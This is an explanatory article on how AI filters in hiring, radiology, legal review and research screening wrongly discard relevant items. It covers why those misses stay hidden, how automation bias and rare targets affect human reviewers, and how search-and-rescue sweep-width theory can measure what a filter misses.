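# Errors of omission in AI triage: how to find what the filter wrongly removed

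## What an AI filter removes and why its mistakes stay hidden

An AI filter is software that selects which items in a review process a person will look at. Hospitals, employers, law firms, banks and researchers use such filters on scans, job applications, documents, transactions and scientific abstracts, usually because there are far too many for people to read. The items the filter holds back form its discard pile, which nobody opens in normal operation. Most of these items are correctly excluded, but occasionally one is relevant, meaning that the person would have wanted to see it, such as a scan with a cancer on it or a document that a court ordered a company to hand over. A relevant item in the discard pile is a false exclusion.

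A filter's reject pile can be very large. Workday, a maker of hiring software, stated in a discrimination suit that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" through its tools in the period at issue, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure is an upper limit on AI filtering because it covers rejections of every sort. Workday argued that its AI cannot reject a candidate unless the employer takes part, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted. The figure also doesn't show how many of those applicants would have been good hires.

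### How a filter sorts, and the two ways it goes wrong

A model scores each item for how likely it is to be relevant. Items that score above a threshold set by the operator go to a human reviewer, and the rest go to the discard pile. A language model may return a word such as "include" or "exclude" instead of a score, but the split is the same. Lowering the threshold catches more of the relevant items but gives the reviewer more to read.

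When the filter forwards an irrelevant item, the reviewer opens it, sees what it is and moves on, losing a minute or two. She can also count such items and complain if there are too many. When the filter removes a relevant item, nobody opens it, so nobody complains, and the log entry looks just like the entries for correct removals. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) explains that extra items add to the reviewing burden, while no later stage can recover a missed item, including any model later trained on the forwarded items. *The Unverified Negatives*, by dgdalisay, uses tuberculosis screening to argue that in diagnostic software a positive result leads to a confirmatory test, while a patient with a negative result is sent home.

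Some false exclusions do come to light. A bank learns of some frauds that its system failed to flag because customers report them. But the reports arrive days late, and some customers rarely check their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out. Employers get no comparable reports, because a rejected applicant who would have done the job well does it somewhere else. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) uses rejected applicants as its example of an outcome that a judge typically cannot observe. It also describes a model in which people become and stay overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of such conditions.

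### One filter in numbers

Take 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are relevant. A filter forwards 10,000 of them to a reviewer, and 900 of those are relevant.

| | Forwarded | Discard pile | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not relevant | 9,100 | 89,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are relevant, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the filter passed on, 900 in 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of relevant items that the filter removed, 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false omission rate is the share of removed items that are relevant, which is the same 100 items out of 90,000, or about 0.11%.

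So 99.9% of the filter's removals are correct, but it has also removed a tenth of the relevant items. The first figure is more comfortable to put in a report, but it is close to worthless, because so few items are relevant that nearly any removal is correct. A filter that removed all 100,000 items would be right 99% of the time.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a version of this trap that affects people who do check. Suppose 1% of a collection is relevant, and an audit establishes that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the whole collection. The filter could still have missed up to half of the relevant items, even though the 0.5% limit sounds strict.

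The reviewer sees neither the 99.9% nor the 10%. She sees only the 10,000 items in the left-hand column, of which 900 are relevant. Her precision is therefore 9%, however many relevant items the filter removed. If it had removed 900 relevant items instead of 100, recall would fall from 90% to 50%, but she would see exactly the same items.

A real case comes close to these proportions. *TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studied a class of bugs in the software that compiles and runs AI models, starting from 7,509 public bug and vulnerability records. Language models screened the records and removed 6,729. The researchers then checked a random sample of 600 removed records, a step that routine use of a filter omits. Two people judged each record without seeing the models' decisions, and four were relevant. That means 99.33% of the sampled removals were correct, but at the same rate the filter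 would have missed about 45 relevant records in total. Since 264 of the forwarded records proved relevant, recall was about 85%, with a range of 70% to 95% because the estimate is based on only four missed records.

Li and colleagues required in advance that at least 95% of the removals be correct, and the filter easily met that standard. It would still have done so with 21 relevant records in the sample, which by the same arithmetic would have meant about 236 missed records and a recall of about 53%. The researchers also reported recall, but a reader who saw only that the filter met the standard would have learned very little about what it lost.

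Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides losses for the same reason. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 sorted more than 24,000 titles and abstracts for six clinical reviews. It was right on 91% of them but lost about a quarter of the papers that belonged in the reviews. GPT-4 is now an old model, but on the paper's own benchmark, eight newer models did only slightly better than seven older ones. The average correlation with the correct decisions rose from 0.347 to 0.365, where 1 would be perfect.

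Agreement between two filters is no more reliable. Suppose two filters each forward 10,000 of the 100,000 items, but they forward none of the same items. They still agree on 80% of the items, because both discarded the same 80,000.

Even recall can be less certain than it looks when nobody has checked the discarded records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared human screeners and language models on 1,131 research abstracts. The two human procedures and the two best-matched GPT-5.4 runs each recovered 82% to 83% of the 316 studies found eligible. But a study could be found eligible only if at least one screening procedure had sent it on for a full reading. The eligibility of the others is unknown, and the researchers refuse to count them as correct removals, calling their figures "operational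 recall". Before the comparison, one reviewer had also removed 4,160 records by title alone, nearly four times the number tested, and the study did not evaluate that step.

### Removal, burial and unlisted options

In the examples so far, the filter takes items out of the queue, which is called hard removal. This is the easiest kind of filtering to examine because the removed items are kept somewhere, their number is known, and anyone with access can sample them.

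Other filters only change the order in which cases are read. US rules for one class of radiology software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans, specify that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). Ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases" (Federal Register, 2020). If such a device overlooks an urgent scan, a radiologist still reads it, but later than she should have, and the delay can be serious.

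That protection comes from the obligation to read to the end of the queue, which nobody has with search results. Researchers who model ranked lists commonly assume that people are less likely to examine an item the lower it ranks, and that they examine nothing beyond some cut-off. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) and *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) both make this assumption. An item ranked below the cut-off is effectively removed, and the cut-off differs between readers. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) uses data from a commercial search engine to distinguish groups of users who look mainly at the first result from groups who read much further down, so the same list hides more from some people than from others.

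*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) explains that people's preference for the top of a list turns minor differences in relevance into large differences in attention. The paper also draws on earlier work about search systems that first fetch a set of candidates and then sort it. In those systems, getting into the candidate set mattered more for whether people saw an item than its final position did. A system that seems only to rank items may therefore also remove some, one step before the part that users see.

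A chatbot that recommends restaurants names a handful of places, and there may be no score, rank or list for the ones it leaves out. An overseer then has no omissions to sample until someone compiles a list of the available options. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, did this for two areas of Bali. He listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars, collected 2,208 answers from four AI assistants, and found that they never recommended 85.6% of the venues. The company that funded the study has a commercial interest in the subject. An assistant that names three to eight venues at a time must leave out most of a large market, and many of those omissions are surely right. The 85.6% is therefore not an error rate, which would require judging which venues deserved a recommendation.

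### Why retraining does not repair the fault

Retraining a filter may not correct its false exclusions, because operators typically retrain on reviewers' judgments, and reviewers have judged only what the filter forwarded. Suppose the 100 false exclusions in the running example are all scans from an older type of machine, and the model scores such scans too low. The reviewers' 10,000 new labels include no relevant scan from that machine. Retraining on them can help the model distinguish the 900 relevant scans from the 9,100 irrelevant ones, so precision may well rise, but the 100 remain excluded.

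Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, discusses the general form of this problem, known as the hot stove effect. A learner that pursues what it rates highly and avoids what it rates poorly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps encountering them, but not its underestimates.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) shows by simulation how the usual performance measures can miss the fault. The starting data contained no successful cases from a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected everyone in that group, both at the start and after every round of retraining. The researchers then measured how well it ranked good cases above bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.811 on the data the system had collected, but 0.660 on a fair sample of the population. A comparison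 system that began with representative data scored 0.795 and 0.756, so an operator who compared the two on collected data would have picked the wrong one.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are type A and the rest are type B. The model has a single weight, which can range from zero to some maximum, and raising it increases type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount. The best weight is zero, at which the lender accepts everyone. If the weight starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only type B applicants, who all repay. Retraining on their records moves the weight straight to the maximum, which fits those records best. With a maximum of 5, the model then estimates a type A applicant's chance of repaying at 0.7%, although the true chance is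 100%.

Both demonstrations were built to fail, so they don't show how often working filters end up like this. Selective looking also doesn't always make a mistake permanent. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people two identical options after misleading early evidence about which was better. The false impression lasted when people were trying to avoid losses, but the experiment found no such effect when they were playing for gains. People can still try the option they like less, but a filter with a fixed threshold never samples the items it rejects unless someone arranges it.

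Ranked lists create a similar feedback loop. People click more on items ranked higher, so a model trained on raw clicks favours whatever the previous ranking put on top, as *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) explains.

Learning theorists study a simplified version of this problem called apple tasting, in which the learner finds out an item's true label only if it predicted "yes". To learn about the items it would reject, it therefore has to accept some of them. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit the first treatment of the problem to Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner's record shows a star in place of a label wherever it predicted "no". These missing labels can make mistakes accumulate faster. When some available rule is perfectly right and the learner sees every label, its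 expected number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows in proportion to the number of items. Raman and colleagues prove that apple tasting adds an intermediate class of problems, in which expected mistakes grow with the square root of the number of items.

The same holds for an overseer, the person responsible for the filter's performance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no number of labels on forwarded items can bound the number of misses. Somebody has to check discarded items, which is slow. In the running example, a random sample of the discarded pile contains one false exclusion per 900 items on average. Huotala and colleagues cite a human pace of 89 seconds per item for screening papers, so finding one false exclusion would take about 22 hours on average. Reading all 90,000 items would take more than 2,200 hours and defeat the purpose of the filter.

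## How people behave when they see only the shortlist

Workday's argument that its AI cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes part is a version of the common reassurance that a human makes the final decision. Job seekers find this persuasive. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between hypothetical hiring procedures. Compared with AI deciding alone, a human decision raised the chance that they picked a procedure by 29 percentage points when it followed AI suggestions and by 26 points when it followed AI screening. The effect was only about a tenth smaller with screening, even though a person who decides after screening may never see some of the applicants.

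### Omission errors in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists first studied this kind of reliance in aviation, where they called it automation bias. It produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map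 were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Professional pilots made such commission errors too. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in a related simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to justify a shutdown.

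The students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%, but their low opinion of it was not enough to keep them watching the gauges. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The gauges stayed on the screen throughout, so students could catch anything the aid missed by checking them. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can't check the items the filter removed.

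### When the alternatives are still on the screen

In most recent experiments with AI recommendations, as in the cockpit, people could see everything they needed to overrule the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés with a simulated AI. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two not. With no recommendations, or balanced ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, about 90% of the selections favoured that group, although participants were free to choose the other candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, the bias in people's choices did not differ significantly from it. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted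 towards them in some conditions. The participants were members of the public doing a hypothetical task.

Radiologists also defer to wrong AI suggestions, despite their training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

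Those figures mix false alarms with false reassurance. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives more detail on reassurance. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. They changed their judgment far more often when the AI found nothing than when it found something. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers of each scan dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. Of the dropped suspicions, 57 concerned women who had cancer. After discussing the flagged cases, the readers missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women with AI, so fewer false alarms partly offset the additional missed cancers.

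Other studies are more encouraging. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion from an AI as after a wrong one from a colleague. So people can catch at least some of an AI's misses when they can see the image, but they lose that chance if a filter removes it.

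### Looking for what the list left out

None of those experiments hid any options, so they can't show whether people look for options that a system hasn't shown them. Allu and Kagan (2026) come closer to testing this in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* Their participants all searched the same catalogue of several thousand New York events for one they would like to attend, and some could win tickets to the event they chose. One group used ordinary menus and a search box, another typed requests to an AI chat, and a third used the menus with an AI search box.

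The chat group did worst. People with both menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with chat alone, and the chat users spent 26% more time. Without a menu, chat users had to guess what was in the catalogue, and they often requested kinds of events it did not contain. They also searched too narrowly and picked from near the top of the results. Newer AI models did not help. People who already wanted a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with chat, which makes sense, because they already knew what to ask for. A reviewer who wonders what a filter has removed usually doesn't know what to ask for, like the people who came without a particular event in mind.

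*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) found the same difficulty among business users evaluating an AI's data analysis. In one task, the AI looked for ways to raise sales but considered only levels of advertising and other inputs that the company had tried before. Every participant overlooked this restriction, even though spending more than ever before is an obvious idea and noticing its absence takes no technical skill. The researchers suggested that the AI's choices were buried in paragraphs of text, or that people struggle to imagine alternatives to them.

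Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, searched beyond the software's shortlist. For each vacancy, the software recommends 100 candidates, and the recruiter can use the list, ignore it, or search more than 180,000 CVs by hand. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies and found that recruiters ignored the list for 21,695 of them (37%). For the rest, they consulted the list and then searched for more candidates themselves.

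These searches changed who was contacted. Kaya and Bogers measured a woman's chance of selection relative to a man's, where 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 at the top of the AI's lists, 0.79 among candidates recruiters contacted from the lists, and 0.88 among those they found by hand afterwards. The recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, so the comparison was not randomised, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired. The study therefore can't show how many good candidates the lists left out.

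Jobindex is also an unusually favourable case. Its recruiters had searched by hand for years before they got the software, and NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that ingrained habits and distrust of AI at first slowed their use of it. They had a working search tool and the authority to ignore the list. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) treats human review as weak evidence of a safeguard unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. A manager who receives ten names and cannot see the other applicants lacks the information, even if she has the authority.

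### Why rare items are hard to spot

Giving the reviewer access to the discard pile does not fully solve the problem, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in simulated baggage screening. When they reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target. Mind wandering may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, concludes that it is the main cause.

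*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices. These laboratory results may overstate the shift in ordinary work. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which professional screeners seldom do. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

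In the mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists read without AI from a list where half the women had cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers, while the original radiologists had caught 61% of them in ordinary screening. But they correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% originally. Different radiologists did the two readings under different conditions, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole gap.

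A filter makes relevant items more common in the shortlist and rarer in the discard pile. In the running example, 1% of all items are relevant, compared with 9% of the forwarded items and 0.11% of the discard pile. The reviewer should therefore miss a smaller share of the relevant items on her list than she would in the unfiltered collection, and a larger share of those in the discard pile. How much larger is uncertain, since few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%. If a spot-check of the discard pile finds nothing, the checker may have missed something.

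### What reviewers miss without a filter

Removing the filter would not eliminate misses either. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans, in which researchers confirmed 176 brain bleeds. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one AI product flagged. A second radiologist caught 16 of those but missed the other eight. The true number of misses could be higher, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had called negative.

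Workload makes this worse. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites one study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer.

In the running example, the reviewer can find more relevant items with the filter than without it, even though the filter wrongly excludes some. If she read all 100,000 items and missed 30% of the relevant ones, as Wolfe's participants did at 1% prevalence, she would find 700. The filter forwards only 900 relevant items, but she will still find more than 700 if she misses fewer than 22% of them. She may well manage that at 9% prevalence and with a tenth of the reading to do. But if she would have missed only 5% on her own, she would have found 950, which is more than the filter forwards. To know which case applies, an operator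 has to measure the reviewer's miss rate as well as the filter's.

Overruling a system doesn't reliably improve its decisions either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

### Which interface measures help

Warnings work better against bad advice than against missing alarms. In a later experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. Those who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training. But the warning did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made a difference to either kind of error. For omissions this is unsurprising,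 because the word could appear only when the aid gave an instruction.

Attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven measures that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues likewise found more detections and more false alarms when they falsely told people that they were missing more cancers than most. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. Kunar's participants had no training in reading mammograms, so radiologists, who already know what is at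 stake, might gain less.

Another approach is to show people when to distrust the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system that labels each AI result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgment in the uncertain cases. Readers caught 95% of cancers with these labels, 73% with standard AI and 62% unaided, with no significant difference in how often they correctly cleared healthy women. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger studies are needed. A filter could use such labels to forward its uncertain cases, but the labels would not help with items it wrongly and confidently removed.

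None of these experiments tested showing people how many items a filter had removed and of what kind. The nearest evidence is from Allu and Kagan, whose participants did as well with AI as with ordinary search once they had a menu of what the catalogue contained. That suggests the kinds matter more than the number. A reviewer could not tell from a count alone how many of the removed items were relevant. But if the false exclusions all came from an older type of scanner, and the display showed that the filter had removed nearly every scan from that type, she would know where to look for them.

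## How search theory measures what a sensor misses

When a checker finds nothing in a discard pile, or an aircraft crew sees no submarine, there may be nothing there or they may have missed it. Search theory is the branch of applied mathematics that quantifies the chance of a miss. It began in the US Navy during the Second World War. Richardson's *Search Theory* traces it to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had worked out many of the basic concepts by the spring of 1942. The US Coast Guard adapted the theory for rescues at sea in the 1950s, and Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) became the standard textbook.

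Rescuers on land were slower to adopt search theory. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, reviewed the published methods for finding lost people and concluded that nobody seemed to have made a comprehensive attempt to apply the theory to those methods.

### Sweep width and coverage

A searcher walking through a wood is more likely to notice an object close to her path than one far to the side. Koopman described this with a curve that gives her chance of spotting an object as she passes, depending on its distance from the path. The area under the curve is the sweep width, W. A searcher who saw everything within a strip of width W and nothing outside it would find the same number of objects as she does.

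*Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) compares two imaginary search groups. One finds every object within 10 metres on either side of its path and none beyond. The other finds half of the objects within 20 metres on either side. Both have a sweep width of 20 metres, because both find the same number of objects per kilometre walked.

Sweep width therefore differs from the greatest distance at which someone can see the object. Until the late 1970s, the Coast Guard's data mostly reflected those greatest distances, so its detection estimates were too high. A vendor's example of a filter catching one very faint tumour can lead to the same overestimate, because one success doesn't show how often the filter catches such tumours.

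If a team walks a total distance L, it effectively sweeps an area of W times L. Dividing by the area of the ground, A, gives the coverage:

C = WL/A

A coverage of 1 means the swept area is as large as the ground. The team may still have missed parts of the ground, because its paths overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Koopman worked out the chance of detection when the path is random and the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the area.

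To derive his formula, cut the path into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so its chance of finding the object is WL/n divided by A, or C/n. Its chance of missing the object is 1 − C/n. If the pieces succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n) multiplied by itself n times. With a coverage of 1, ten pieces give 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9%, and a hundred pieces give 36.6%. As the pieces get shorter, the figure settles at exp(−1), or 36.8%. For any coverage, the limit is exp(−C), so:

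detection probability = 1 − exp(−C)

This is the random-search formula, also called the exponential detection function. A detection function is any rule that turns search effort into a detection probability. Here, a coverage of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of detection, 1 gives 63%, 2 gives 86% and 3 gives 95%. Returns diminish because searchers spend more and more of their time on ground where they would already have found the object.

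An organised search can do better than a random one. A perfect sensor moving along evenly spaced lanes would reach 100% detection at a coverage of 1. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) uses random search as a baseline for judging organised searches, but adds that it may also be a reasonable estimate of what they achieve, given the uncertainties of a real operation.

Koester and colleagues give an example in which four people search a wood for two hours at half a kilometre per hour. Together they walk 4 kilometres, and with a sweep width of 106 metres they effectively sweep about 0.42 square kilometres. The wood's area is 0.25 square kilometres, so the coverage is 1.7 and the detection probability is 82%.

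The 82% chance of detection applies only if the missing person is in the wood. The probability of success is the chance that the target is in the area multiplied by the detection probability. If there is a 40% chance that the person is in this wood, the search has a 33% chance of success. A planner who considered only the detection probability might choose the wrong wood to search.

### Measuring sweep width with planted dummies

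Koopman derived one sweep width from physical assumptions. He imagined an observer in a patrol aircraft looking for the wake of a warship, and assumed that the chance of noticing the wake in one glance is proportional to how large it appears. From a distance the observer sees the flat wake at a shallow angle, so its apparent size falls with the cube of the distance. At twice the distance, the observer is an eighth as likely to notice the wake in one glance.

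Rescue planners used this model for about 50 years, although they seldom searched for warships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, it often worked surprisingly well for medium and large objects in ideal conditions, but was generally too optimistic for small objects or in poor conditions. Planners needed measurements of the objects they searched for.

Koester and colleagues made such measurements on land, in five trials across the United States. They built human-sized dummies in three colours, chosen after studying what lost people had worn: white with an orange safety vest, blue, and green. They placed the dummies at random along courses of two to four kilometres, and at two sites they added a hat or a glove as a clue. The courses were walked by 116 people, most of them experienced rescuers, each with a companion who recorded what they spotted.

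Because the researchers knew where every dummy was, they could count misses as well as finds. They looked for the distance from the path at which the number of dummies missed closer in equalled the number found further out. Twice that distance is the sweep width. The results, in metres, were:

| Object | Washington, summer | Virginia, summer | Virginia, winter | California, summer | New Mexico, spring |
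|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and orange dummy | 36 | 73 | 142 | 82 | 62 |
| Blue dummy | 32 | 54 | 106 | 61 | 67 |
| Green dummy | 17 | 31 | – | 16 | – |
| Hat or glove | 8 | – | – | 20 | – |

The researchers distrust the 142-metre figure because it depends on only four dummies. Even without that figure, the same dummy was about twice as detectable in California as in Washington, where dense undergrowth hid it. In most places the orange vest made a dummy easier to see, but in New Mexico the blue dummy was slightly easier to see, perhaps because the ground there was rusty brown.

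Suppose the four people in the earlier example walk their 4 kilometres through the Virginia wood in summer, taking the same paths with the same care whatever the missing person is wearing. By the random-search formula, they have a 69% chance of finding someone in white and orange, 58% for someone in blue and 39% for someone in green.

Searchers in the Virginia summer trial spotted 62% of the white and orange dummies, 54% of the blue ones and 29% of the green ones. The formula had predicted 50%, 40% and 38%, so it underestimated detection of the easy targets and overestimated detection of the hard one. Even this was a lenient test, because the sweep widths in the calculation came from the same trial. Pooling all three groups gives a detection rate of about 48%, which would badly mislead anyone looking for a person in green.

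### Differences between searchers

Searchers who are better at finding one target can be worse at finding another. In California, ten people on horseback covered the same course as the walkers. Their sweep width for the white and orange dummy was 57 metres, compared with 82 for the walkers, possibly because they were busy controlling their horses. For the green dummy, the riders' sweep width was 22 metres, compared with 16 for the walkers. The green dummies were on the easier half of the course, where riders could take advantage of their height. Across the trials, six colour-blind searchers also found fewer of the white and orange dummies than other people did, but more of the green ones.

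Tiredness also did the most harm when the target was hard to see. Searchers who reported feeling drowsy found 8% fewer of the white and orange dummies than alert searchers, but 42% fewer of the blue ones and 51% fewer of the green ones. Only three people said they were drowsy, so the exact figures are unreliable. Neither years in rescue work nor the number of past searches predicted how many dummies a person found.

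Some misses had nothing to do with eyesight. Many people missed one orange glove that lay less than a foot from the path, although everyone saw the bones of a freshly killed animal near it.

Searchers were also poor judges of their own performance. After the walk, each estimated what share of the dummies they had found. Only 22% of these estimates were within ten percentage points of the truth, while 48% were too high and 30% too low. Searchers who gave higher estimates tended to have found slightly fewer dummies. Koester and colleagues therefore advise planners to calculate the chance of detection from measured sweep widths, as rescue services at sea already do. An operator who asks a language model to estimate the chance that it missed something should likewise test those estimates on known items before relying on them.

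The sweep widths from these trials may be too large for a real search for one missing person. Everyone taking part knew there were dummies to find, and the Virginia summer course had 41 in less than three kilometres. The baggage-screening experiments found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The researchers acknowledge that their volunteers expected to find something, but think the lack of urgency roughly cancels this out. They base this on their experience and offer no data.

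They also suggest that a sweep width is stable after about 100 chances to spot a given type of object. Their results in Virginia mostly support this, but in California the sweep width for the white and orange dummy was 70 metres after 105 chances and 82 metres after 255. A hundred known items is therefore a reasonable start for testing a filter on one kind of item, but the estimate could still change with more.

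### The same terms applied to an AI filter

For an AI filter, the area is the collection of items it receives. Effort is how much the model examines those items, for example how many times it reads each one or how long it can reason about it. Sweep width corresponds to the filter's ability to recognise a particular kind of relevant item. This ability depends on the model, the item, the quality of the input and the threshold, and it increases when the threshold is lowered.

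The detection probability for one kind of item is the filter's recall on that kind. The probability of success also depends on what happens before and after the filter. Suppose a law firm collects 95% of the relevant documents, its filter passes on 90% of those, and its reviewers recognise 80% of those they receive. The chance that a relevant document is collected, passed on and recognised is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. Improving the filter cannot recover the 5% that the firm never collected.

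Coverage in search theory includes the sweep width. If a filter can't recognise a certain kind of item, its sweep width for that kind is zero, and so is its coverage of that kind, however many items it has scored. An operator may say that the filter scored every item, but this is full coverage only in the everyday sense, like that of a searcher who has walked past every tree in the wood. It rules out one kind of failure, in which the system skips a file or crashes halfway through a batch.

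As with the dummies, a single average can hide this. Suppose a filter screens scans that include 1,000 cancers, 50 of them of a rare type:

| | Cancers | Passed on | Removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 950 | 925 | 25 | 97.4% |
| Rare type | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The operator can truthfully report a recall of 95% even though a patient with the rare type has a 50% chance of being missed. The rare type makes up 5% of the cancers but half of the false exclusions. If the filter got worse and removed all 50 of the rare cancers, overall recall would fall only to 92.5%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

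A bigger general test is an inefficient way to find the problem. A random set of 200 cancers would include only about ten of the rare type. If the filter caught five of them, its true recall on that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If it caught 50 out of 100 rare cancers, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%. The operator therefore has to gather or plant rare cases on purpose, just as the rescuers put out green dummies as well as orange ones.

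A filter that scores each item separately against a fixed threshold has one advantage over the people in the wood. Its recall doesn't fall just because relevant items become rare, as long as the mix of relevant items stays the same. A filter that forwards a fixed number of items lacks this advantage, because whether it forwards an item also depends on how the others score.

### Where the comparison breaks down

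A rescue team usually looks for one person and stops when it finds them, while a filter's operator is looking for an unknown number of items. With many targets, detection probability becomes a proportion, so a 90% chance of finding each one means finding about 900 out of 1,000. The arithmetic carries over easily because Koopman defined sweep width by imagining a sensor passing through a swarm of objects. But the operator can't tell from the items found how many remain, and so has no clear sign that the search is over.

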